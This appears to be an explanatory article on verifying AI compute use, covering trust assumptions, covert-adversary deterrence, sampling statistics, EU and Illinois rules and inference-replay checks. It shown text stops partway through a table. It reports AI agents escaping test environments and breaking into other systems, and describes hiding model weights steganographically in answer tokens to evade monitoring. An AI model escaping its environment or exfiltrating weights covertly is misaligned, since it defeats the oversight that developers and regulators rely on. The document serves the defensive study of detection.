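# Trust Assumptions in AI Compute Verification: Semi-Trusted and Adversarial Provers

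## What it means to trust an operator of AI chips

AI compute verification means checking claims about what an organisation does with its AI chips. A regulator may want to know whether a company has trained a larger model than it reported, or a state that has signed an agreement on AI may want to know whether the other side is keeping it. Chips are well suited to such checks because the largest AI projects use thousands of them for months, and a building full of chips is much harder to hide than a file of code or data. Most verification methods are still designs or prototypes. Whether a method works depends heavily on what the verifier can take on trust from the chip operator.

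The literature takes the terms *prover* and *verifier* from cryptography. The prover owns or operates the chips and makes claims about their use, and the verifier wants evidence for those claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, allows the prover to be a private company or a whole government, and the verifier to be a government body or an independent third party. Usually neither party trusts the other, because the prover might make false claims and the verifier might steal the prover's secrets.

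A company that owns a data centre with 20,000 AI chips might tell a foreign government that the building does only inference. A present-day AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and code that applies them to an input. *Training* sets the weights: the chips run data through the model, measure the error and adjust the weights, repeatedly, for weeks or months. *Inference* uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer users' prompts. Both activities consist mostly of the same multiplications and additions on the same chips, so counting the chips is not enough to tell which one is happening. The distinction matters for any agreement to pause AI development, under which states might keep using their existing models while nobody trains new ones. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification*, a research note on such pauses, compares the checking they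 would need with the verification of nuclear treaties.

The work is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. Lawmakers have used this measure to set thresholds. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

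Suppose the government wants more than the company's word. It could ask the company to log the prompt, the answer, the model version and any random numbers used to generate the answer for every request. The company will not hand over this log because it contains customers' conversations, but it can send a *hash* of each entry, which is a short string that a public function computes from the entry. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the entry or find a second entry with the same hash. The company mixes a secret random number into each entry before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry and compare hashes. The hash serves as a *commitment*, which means that it fixes the entry without revealing it.

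Later the government picks some of the hashes at random. The company must load the matching entries into a guarded machine, which runs the stated model again on the stated prompt and compares the result with the logged answer, a process called *replay*. If the company had logged a training step as an answer to a user, replay would not reproduce that answer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a whole system for rival states built around this sequence. The commitment stops the company from changing entries once it learns which ones the government wants to see, but it does not ensure that the entries were true when logged.

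### Semi-honest, malicious and covert parties

Cryptographers classify adversaries by what they are prepared to do. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes the two classical kinds, semi-honest and malicious, and adds a third, covert. A *semi-honest* party, often called *honest-but-curious*, follows the agreed procedure exactly but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may do anything. A *covert* party may also depart from the procedure in any way, but does not want to be caught.

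The choice among the three depends partly on efficiency. Protocols that are safe against semi-honest parties run fast but give weak guarantees, and Aumann and Lindell consider them suitable only where the participants essentially trust each other. Protocols that are safe against malicious parties give strong guarantees, but in 2010 few of them were efficient enough to use.

The term "honest-but-curious" doesn't fit a broadly cooperative AI company acting as a prover. The prover has essentially agreed to report what its chips did, so if it follows this procedure, it has already reported truthfully. Replay could still reveal honest mistakes, but not deception. The prover also has little to be curious about, since the records are its own. A truthful prover can still break the rules. Baker and colleagues mention an operator that openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it lacks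 a required approval. Catching this requires reading the declaration carefully, which is a different task from checking whether it is true.

The verifier is the party with something to be curious about. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes taken in an MIT cryptography course, gives the standard definitions. *Soundness* means that a false claim almost never passes, whatever strategy a cheating prover chooses, and no version of the definition assumes a well-behaved prover. The words "honest" and "malicious" describe the verifier, in the definition of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. An honest verifier picks its challenges by tossing fair coins, while a malicious one picks them to extract information from the prover. In a data centre, a malicious verifier would be an inspector who is supposed to draw log entries at random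 but asks for the ones from a defence ministry's account.

*PAC to the Future* (2026), on proofs about privacy-protecting computations, assumes this pairing. The server doing the computation may cheat in any way it can, while the client checking it follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives.

The honest-but-curious model also suits a cloud host when the customer's concern is confidentiality. The host runs the customer's program as asked, but its staff could read the memory while it runs. If the customer instead wants to check that the host ran the model they are paying for, the host becomes a prover. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial service answered with the right model, treats this host as fully malicious. The host may collude with other customers, choose its settings to deceive, and abandon a proof that is going badly and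 try again. The design guards against cheats that ordinary companies, not just hostile states, could have a motive for: sending a request to a cheaper model, doing the arithmetic at lower precision, and skipping some of the model's layers.

### Trust in parts

"Trusting the operator" bundles together at least six assumptions. A verifier can grant some of them and refuse the rest.

| Assumption | What it means for the inference-only data centre | What the operator could do if it is false |
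|---|---|---|
| Accurate declarations | Every logged answer came from the stated model and prompt | Log a training step as a user's request |
| Complete declarations | No significant work ran outside the log | Train on chips that the log shows as idle |
| Untampered hardware | Nobody has altered the chips, meters or seals | Rewire a meter so that it reads low |
| Honest software | Drivers and monitoring programs report what the chips do | Patch the counter that reports how busy a chip is |
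| Honest chip supplier | The maker has built in no back door and guards its signing keys | Forge a chip's certificates with keys from the maker |
| No collusion with the government | The host state would not help to hide a breach | Have state inspectors sign off on a false log |

Trusting an operator's account of its work to be accurate is often separate from trusting it to be complete. Kimpson and colleagues study how much hidden computation a power meter can rule out. They assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. The prover can manipulate everything else, including the machine's number formats, clock speeds and idle states. Their method therefore assumes the account is accurate in order to test whether it is complete, and they say explicitly that a power meter cannot confirm the declared work by itself. Replaying logged answers, by contrast,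 tests whether the log is accurate but cannot detect work the operator left out.

The hardware assumptions also differ between a cloud customer and a verifier. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a certificate of what ran there. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that users of today's versions have to trust the manufacturer and also trust everyone with physical access to the chip not to attack it. For someone renting a server, the people with physical access are the staff of a reputable cloud company, while for a verifier, the party with access is the prover, whom the verifier already suspects.

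The assumption about the government differs in that it concerns a relation between two parties. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a small-scale analogue, in which the verifier may give a computationally demanding part of its checking to an outside worker. When the cryptography doesn't cover such a check, the result is safe if at least one of the prover and the worker computes as instructed and nobody controls both. Similarly, a company and its own ministry are independent only if the ministry would report the company. Cankaya assumes that the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all of its domestic companies. He also doubts that commercial vendors could resist a foreign intelligence service or their own government.

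A failure in one row can cause failures in others. If the operator has tampered with the meter, its readings are no longer evidence about completeness, and if the chip's maker has handed over its keys, a certificate that the software is genuine may be forged.

A *semi-trusted* prover is one to which the verifier grants some of these assumptions but not others, so the term means little unless the writer specifies which. Some cryptographers use "semi-trusted" to mean honest-but-curious, while others reserve it for a third party that might misbehave alone but would not collude with anyone. Writers on chip policy often classify settings by how adversarial they are instead. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for security features built into AI chips.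 It uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to circumvent those features, including a domestic company that evades a regulation but otherwise has good relations with the government.

### What there is to check, and with what access

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four subgoals, starting from a framework the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. They focus on large-scale use, roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

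1. Declared uses are accurate. The company's logged answers came from the model and the prompts in the log.
2. Declared uses are compliant. The model has the approvals and properties that the rules demand, and the answers do not serve a forbidden purpose.
3. Known clusters have no large undeclared use. The 20,000 chips did nothing substantial that is missing from the log.
4. No hidden clusters exist, whether in a secret building or scattered over many small sites.

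If all four subgoals are met, every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules. A prover that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one subgoal, and it will pick the one where the verifier is least likely to notice. A regime that would catch a violation with probability 95% on three of the subgoals and 20% on the fourth therefore has about a 20% chance of catching such a prover. Baker and colleagues note an exception to this rule of thumb, because a prover might spread a large violation over several subgoals in portions too small to detect in any of them. They suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold within each subgoal at half of what the overall rule allows.

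The verifier does not need to check the subgoals it takes on trust, but it needs some kind of access to check the rest. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even ordinary human audits require some access and some trust. Five access rights cover most proposals.

The weakest right is the right to reports, meaning declarations, logs and documents that the prover writes. They contain only what the prover chose to include, though a false statement in a signed report can harm the prover later. Remote readings, from meters or from the chips' own counters, are the next weakest. Their value depends on who controls the instrument. Kimpson and colleagues observe that utilisation counters and on-chip clocks read silicon that the operator controls, whereas a sensor on the power feed is outside that silicon.

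A verifier with a right of entry can count racks, trace cables, check seals and take away a sample of chips to examine. It may also be allowed to install devices such as network taps, which copy or hash the traffic on a cable. These devices create a security risk for the prover because they might leak its traffic.

The last right is to see secret weights, code and data. The second subgoal is hard to reach without some form of this access, because finding out whether a model has a forbidden capability requires testing the model. But the verifier's staff don't have to see the secrets themselves. Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters that both sides help to secure, which can take in a great deal of information but output only a short verdict, such as pass or fail. Cankaya proposes a similar division, in which the verifier holds only signed hashes and the prover keeps the readable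 records until there is a challenge.

These rights have no fixed order, so a verifier might test a model in such a cluster without ever entering the data centre. Some useful evidence requires none of the five rights, since three of the six verification "layers" in Baker and colleagues' plan rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. More access does not remove every reason for distrust. An inspector can examine a chip and still not know whether its maker built in a back door, so Cankaya lists processors that the relying party did not make domestically as untrusted even after inspection.

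### Deterring a prover that fears exposure

Most organisations fall somewhere between those that would cheat whatever the consequences and those that can be relied on never to cheat. Aumann and Lindell defined the covert adversary to describe this middle ground. Their examples come from business, politics and diplomacy, where nobody can assume honesty but exposure is embarrassing and expensive. The definition quantifies the risk of exposure with a *deterrence factor* ε, which is above 0 and at most 1. If ε = 1/2, a cheating strategy that is certain to achieve its aim has at least a 50% chance of being detected by the other parties. The guarantee doesn't rule out successful cheating.

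What this buys is efficiency. In their general protocol, one party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the computation that the two want to carry out jointly. The other party picks one copy at random for actual use and demands to see the inside of all the rest. A single doctored copy escapes only if it happens to be the one in use, which has probability 1/ℓ. The full formula has a second factor, for a precaution that splits each input bit into m random shares:

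$$\varepsilon = \left(1-\frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1-2^{-m+1}\right)$$

Setting ℓ = m = 3 gives ε = 1/2, and ℓ = m = 10 gives about 9/10. A competing protocol of the time, secure against malicious parties, required communication that grew with a parameter of at least 680. The covert protocol uses ℓ in place of that parameter.

In a weaker variant of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheater keeps what it gained even when the others catch it, whereas in the strongest variant a cheater that is caught gets nothing. AI verification looks closer to the weaker variant, because an operator that trains a forbidden model and is exposed a month later still has the weights, unless somebody can make it delete them and confirm that it has.

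Cankaya turns the idea into a condition. Let $q$ be the chance of detection, $C$ the cost to the prover of being caught and $G$ its gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

$$q \times C > G.$$

He credits this inequality to Aumann and Lindell, but they say only in words that a party weighs the risk against the benefit. The inequality applies to a cheater that keeps the gain $G$ even when caught and loses $C$ with probability $q$. If being caught also wipes out the gain, the condition weakens to $qC > (1-q)G$. The difference is large when detection is likely. At $q = 0.95$, $C$ must exceed about $1.05G$ in the first case and about $0.05G$ in the second. A way to make violators hand over or destroy what they trained could therefore deter cheating as much as a lot of extra detection would.

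Neither $C$ nor $G$ is easy to put a figure on. For a company the cost might be a fine or the loss of a licence. For a state that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model, $G$ could be so large that no realistic penalty outweighs it. Cankaya's argument for the covert model, even between rival states, is that a member of an agreement wants any evasion to stay hidden, so that one failure to stay hidden is enough to expose it. An openly malicious attacker can try again as often as it likes. The argument covers only provers that still value the agreement. A prover that is ready to walk out can turn the inspectors away at the gate, and what the verifier then gets is a warning. (Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation from such a refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.)

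Another weakness of the covert model is that it can be unclear whether a prover has been caught cheating. Cankaya writes that a hash may fail to match because of attempted evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a fault in the verifier's software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Much of the deterrent is lost if the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every glitch as a breach. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and end with a finding of either error or malice.

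In the original covert protocols, the honest party cannot prove to others the cheating it has detected, which *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes as a drawback. In 2012, the cryptographers Asharov and Orlandi extended the model so that the honest party obtains a proof that any third party can check. Such a proof seems almost indispensable for a treaty, because much of the cost $C$ comes from the reactions of states that did not take part in the verification. The $q$ in the inequality is therefore the chance that the verifier both detects the cheating and can prove it to others.

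### How far random checks go

In most proposals the chance of detection comes from random sampling. Say the operator has committed to its log, one entry per answered request, and a fraction $p$ of the entries are false. An entry that the verifier draws at random is genuine with probability $1-p$, and $n$ draws in a row are all genuine with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the verifier hits at least one false entry is therefore

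$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a cheating rate of 0.1% and 3,000 checks, the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding a false entry, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the cheating rate. A rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks, and with only 3,000 the chance of detection is 26%. The loss from being caught would then have to be nearly four times the gain to deter a cheater that keeps its gain even when caught.

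The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre. Three thousand checks are as effective for a log of a billion entries, where they cover 0.0003% of the total, as for a log of a million. This is the main reason people think large data centres can be checked with a manageable amount of work. However, a fixed number of checks can only reliably detect false entries above a certain fraction of the log, and 0.1% of a billion entries is a million. A verifier that cares about the total amount of hidden computation therefore has to look for lower rates as data centres grow, which takes more checks. Baker and colleagues say they confine their scheme to large-scale use partly because small violations can be lost in statistical noise when sampling.

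The formula holds only if every unit of work is in the log. If the operator trains without logging the work, the fraction of false entries is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many entries the verifier draws. Something outside the log has to establish that the log is complete. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, for example, all traffic in and out of the isolated chips passes through a device belonging to the verifier, which records the commitments. The commitments must also exist before the verifier draws entries, and the operator must be unable to influence the draw. A malicious prover will start again whenever the random challenge is unfavorable, so *FlashProve-Next* includes abandoned and retried proofs in its security budget, with a default allowance of $2^{64}$ attempts.

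It also assumes that every check is sound, so that a false entry always fails and a genuine one always passes. If a check catches a false entry only half of the time, the effective rate is $p/2$, and 3,000 checks give 78% instead of 95%. Doubling the number of checks would fix that, but it would not fix a blind spot, which is a type of false entry that passes every time. Checks that fail genuine entries bring back the problem of blame. If one genuine entry in a thousand fails to reproduce for innocent reasons, an honest data centre will produce three failures in 3,000 checks on average. One that cheats at a rate of 0.1% will produce about six, and the verifier could easily confuse the two after a single round of checks.

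Random sampling is likely to catch cheating only if the cheating is spread over many log entries. If one entry in a billion is false, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.0003% chance of including it. Missing that entry is harmless if an entry can hold no more work than one answer to one user. But if an entry can be any size, the operator can put an entire training run into it and almost certainly avoid detection. The rules therefore have to cap how much computation, and how much data going in and out, a single entry may contain.

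## A company that reports its computing to a regulator

In the simplest arrangement, a company calculates how much computation it used and reports the figure to a regulator, which has no logs to sample or instruments to read. The regulator relies on the company to count honestly and on the law to deter false reports. A company that misreports risks fines, its employees may report the breach, and outside auditors may read its internal documents. None of this proves what the chips did. The arrangement assumes that the company is at worst a covert adversary, one that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it, and that the state enforcing the law wants to know the truth.

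### Two estimates of the same training run

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations. As Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains, the law presumes that a model above this threshold carries "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. The company behind the model must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, within two weeks of reaching the threshold. The company estimates the number of operations itself and must record its method. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

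The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow two methods. The first starts from the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip is rated at $10^{15}$ operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so say they reach 40% of that speed (their *utilisation*). The total is

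$$10^{4}\times 10^{15}\times 0.4\times 7.776\times 10^{6}\approx 3.1\times 10^{25}.$$

The second method starts from the model's architecture. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, which here means the weights, and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as much again. That makes about six operations per parameter per token. With 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens,

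$$6ND = 6\times 4\times 10^{11}\times 1.3\times 10^{13}\approx 3.1\times 10^{25}.$$

This company crosses the EU threshold on day 29, so its notification is due around day 43, when less than half of the training is done.

The company may choose either method, but doing both takes little extra work and can reveal mistakes. If the run had used 15,000 chips but the inventory had omitted a second cluster of 5,000, the architecture estimate would be 50% higher than the hardware estimate. The two can also differ when nobody has made a mistake. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the total must include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training. The $6ND$ formula for the main run leaves out the computing used to generate that data. A regulator therefore has to tolerate some disagreement,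 but a 30% tolerance on a total of $3.1\times 10^{25}$ could leave $9.3\times 10^{24}$ unexplained, enough to train a second model just short of the threshold.

The company supplies the inputs to both estimates, so their agreement is no evidence that the company is honest. If it wants to avoid notifying the AI Office, it can claim that training stopped after 28 days and that the chips spent the other 62 days answering users.

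| | What happened | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Utilisation in training | 40% | 40% |
| Days of training | 90 | 28 |
| Days of answering users | 0 | 62 |
| Parameters | 400 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 13 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Hardware estimate | $3.1\times 10^{25}$ | $9.7\times 10^{24}$ |
| Architecture estimate | $3.1\times 10^{25}$ | $9.6\times 10^{24}$ |

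The false estimates agree to within about 1%, and both are below the threshold. The entries for chips, utilisation and parameters are true, so a regulator that counted the chips or the parameters would find nothing wrong. It would need independent evidence of what the chips were doing after day 28. If the company is under domestic law, the most likely source is someone who worked on the run.

### The European Commission's powers

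The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the Commission can escalate. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model.

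The Commission therefore sees the documents that it requests and the company provides, and at the second stage it may get access to the model. The first requests went out in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq). One set covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list the amount of computation among the subjects, so for now the figure that decides which models face the strictest duties seems to rest on the companies' own calculations.

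Self-reporting can be incomplete even without deceit, as became clear in the autumn of 2026. During tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Act obliges companies to report such incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in early November that the Commission had received reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explanation that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If agents can start jobs on a company's chips without anyone approving them, the company's reports of its computing could also be incomplete, because it can't declare a workload it has not noticed.

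The Commission responded with more questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from The Future Society and other civil society groups. The groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about compute use. The AI Office has meanwhile opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler.

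### Annual audits in Illinois

Recent laws in California and New York, like much of the EU's AI Act, require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) singles out Illinois for adding independent verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning, so it would not cover the company in the example. From 2028, a developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the framework and reporting rules. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

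The auditor sees far more than the state does. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies away. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and list the information the auditor reviewed. The developer then removes trade secrets and security-related information, publishes the rest and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It keeps an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

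This is a sensible way to let someone check a company without giving its secrets to a government. But the audit covers only the safety framework and the published reports. Those reports don't have to include a count of operations, and neither does the disclosure statement that developers must file from 2027, although the agency may ask for more in the statement. A developer that puts its model at $9\times 10^{25}$ operations doesn't need an auditor, so the audit is unlikely to catch a company that avoids it by reporting a false count.

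The fines are also a weak deterrent. They stop at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while the companies covered have revenue of at least $500 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run in the example would cost $43 million, and it is less than a third of the size that the Illinois law covers. By the inequality for covert adversaries, a $1 million fine deters only a gain of less than $1 million, even if detection is certain. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for the smallest company in this class and more for larger ones. In Illinois, most of the deterrent has to come from the damage that exposure would do to a company's standing with customers, investors and other regulators.

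Whistleblowers make exposure more likely, and the Act forbids developers to silence or punish them, but its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster would know that training went on after day 28, yet may well fall outside that definition and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

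### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

US federal policy relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty. It also doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

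The accord also sends audit findings to different recipients than the Illinois law does. Outside auditors report to the board committee, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. None of the four layers includes a step for reporting to a regulator or the public, so a government would learn only what a company chose to share. The layers cover how models behave and do not include a count of operations. A separate federal framework for the most capable models is even harder to judge, because the administration reportedly finalised it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

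Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged somewhat more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators (outside specialists who work inside the company). The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who was present during training and could read the cluster's job schedule would have a good chance of noticing 62 days of undeclared training, which someone who reads documents once a year could easily miss. The evaluator would also see more secrets than the auditor in Illinois. How useful the arrangement is depends on which systems the evaluator may look at, whether the company can end the arrangement, and whether the evaluator may take a suspicion to a regulator. A pledge alone gives outsiders no right to see those systems, to remain at the company,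 or to report to a regulator.

Voluntary commitments in this industry warrant some caution. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 press reports that leading AI companies had in some cases fallen short of promises to invest in safety and had suppressed whistleblowers.

### The cloud provider as a witness

A company that rents its chips from a cloud provider leaves records with that provider. The United Nations brief outlines a scheme in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before releasing the chips. Airlines already make similar checks on passenger lists, and banks on their customers' identities. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also see cloud providers as possible trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation.

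The provider needs to know how many chips a customer used and for how long, because it bills for them. The run in the example comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. At full rated speed those chips could have done at most $7.8\times 10^{25}$ operations, whatever software they ran. The invoice alone therefore shows that the customer could not have passed the Illinois threshold on this rental. It also shows that training at an average utilisation above 13% over the whole 90 days would have passed the EU's. (The ceiling depends on the number format. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, and if the rating was for 16-bit numbers, the ceiling doubles to $1.6\times 10^{26}$ and the first conclusion no longer holds.)

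It is much harder to see what the chips were computing. Customers rent them on the understanding that the provider will not read their data, code or weights, and many encrypt them. The invoice would be the same for the true and false accounts in the table, since the chips were busy for 90 days in both. Billing records can therefore expose a company that hides chips, but are little use for detecting a false description of the work.

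A developer can also split its computing between providers. If it trains a model with one and fine-tunes it with another, neither sees the total that counts under the Illinois law. A regulator could add up the invoices if both providers report to it and both know who the customer really is. The United Nations brief points to a harder case, in which developers rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

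The arrangement fails when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so the same management produces both the record of chip-hours and the report to the regulator, and neither can independently confirm the other. Partial ties also weaken the evidence. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The Illinois law would bar a company with such a stake from auditing the developer, but the United Nations outline has no equivalent rule for cloud providers. Some outside records exist even for a company that owns its data centres. By the brief's estimate, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so its deliveries limit how many a company can have, though they don't show how the company used them.

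### When the state is part of the deception

All of these safeguards depend on a public office taking action. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. Protected disclosures go to state or federal authorities or to people inside the company. The public cannot use freedom-of-information requests to obtain incident reports, employees' reports or the auditor's working papers. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity. These choices are reasonable in a law that governs companies. But if the government itself wanted a secret training run, the office that receives the complaint, the auditor and the cloud provider would all answer to it or come under its pressure.

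If a government colludes with the company, a foreign government has only the published, redacted documents and cannot tell a genuine audit from a staged one. Fines do not help either, because the colluding government can return the money. Employees who report violations to another state also need different protections, because they have to fear their own government.

The EU is unusual in that the companies it has questioned most closely are American. The Commission does not need Washington's permission to send questions, and American officials could not quietly end its inquiry. But its main leverage is access to the European market, so it has little power over a model that a company trains for its own government and never offers in Europe. Cloud providers do not solve this problem. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne doubt that all parties would trust any single entity with such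 a detailed view of their AI programmes.

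## A laboratory that checks its own inference servers

An honest company can still make a false declaration to its regulator, because its AI agents may act without authorisation, as some agents did in 2026. Ordinary software bugs can also make a declaration false. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its servers from choosing the most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

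When a laboratory checks itself, the prover is the group of servers that answer users' prompts, and the verifier is the laboratory's security team, which checks them with a separate machine. The team trusts the management, the logs and its own machine, but not the inference servers, because an insider or a hacker may have taken one over.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who fully controls an inference server and wants to send the model's weights to an accomplice outside. The accomplice can pose as a customer and send any prompts. A large service sends out hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day, and the attacker can hide the weights in them. Hiding a message inside harmless-looking data is called *steganography*.

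A language model writes one token at a time. Wherever "big" and "large" would both fit, the choice between them can carry one bit. If nobody checks the answers, the attacker can pick any token in the vocabulary, so each token can carry about 16 bits. Filters that look for strings of digits or improbable text catch crude attempts, but a careful attacker can avoid them by choosing only words that sound natural in context.

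The proposed defence relies on the fact that the model's choices are supposed to be reproducible. At each position the model computes a score for every token, and a random number generator then picks one, favouring high scores. The generator starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same "random" numbers. The check has four steps:

1. The server that faces the users logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
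2. The verification server draws a random sample of the log.
3. It replays the sampled answers with a trusted copy of the model and the logged seed.
4. It scores each token by how well it fits the replay, and the team investigates answers that fit badly.

If the verification server generated its own answer, a difference in one token would change everything after it. The server therefore processes the prompt and the logged answer together and computes which token it would have chosen at each position. It can do this for all positions in parallel (called *prefill*), which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the answer token by token.

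Honest answers also fail to match now and then, so the team needs a larger sample than it would if every mismatch proved an attack. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 will include at least one of them with 99% probability. A team that wants 100 such answers before it acts has to draw 12,460 to get them with the same probability.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

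An AI chip splits each long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. How it does this depends partly on the chip's generation, because different generations have circuits that add up different numbers of products at once. It also depends on the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, which differ between software versions. When several chips share the work of a single layer, the layout matters too. Servers also process many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software may pick a different kernel for a batch of 5 than for a batch of 4. The batch size changes from moment to moment with the traffic, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers a minute later.

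These differences are tiny, but they can change a token when two candidates are almost tied, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, although the program always took the highest-scoring token. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the runs split at about 5% of the points in the resulting tree of answers. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the runs split at only 0.2% of the points, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the conditions on a busy service.

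The same pattern appears in models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that repeated runs of these models gave identical results, but that the results changed with batch size in some software and with processor type in other software.

### Scoring a token against its replay

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is a statistical test that allows for this noise. Its main version works with the sampling method used by vLLM, a popular inference program. For each token $i$, the program adds random noise $g_i$, which it derives from the seed, to the model's score $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the highest sum. The *temperature* $T$ sets how much the noise counts. If the log contains token $t^*$, the test measures how far that token falls short of the replay's winner:

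$$\delta=\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}).$$

Take $T=1$ and three candidates:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Sum |
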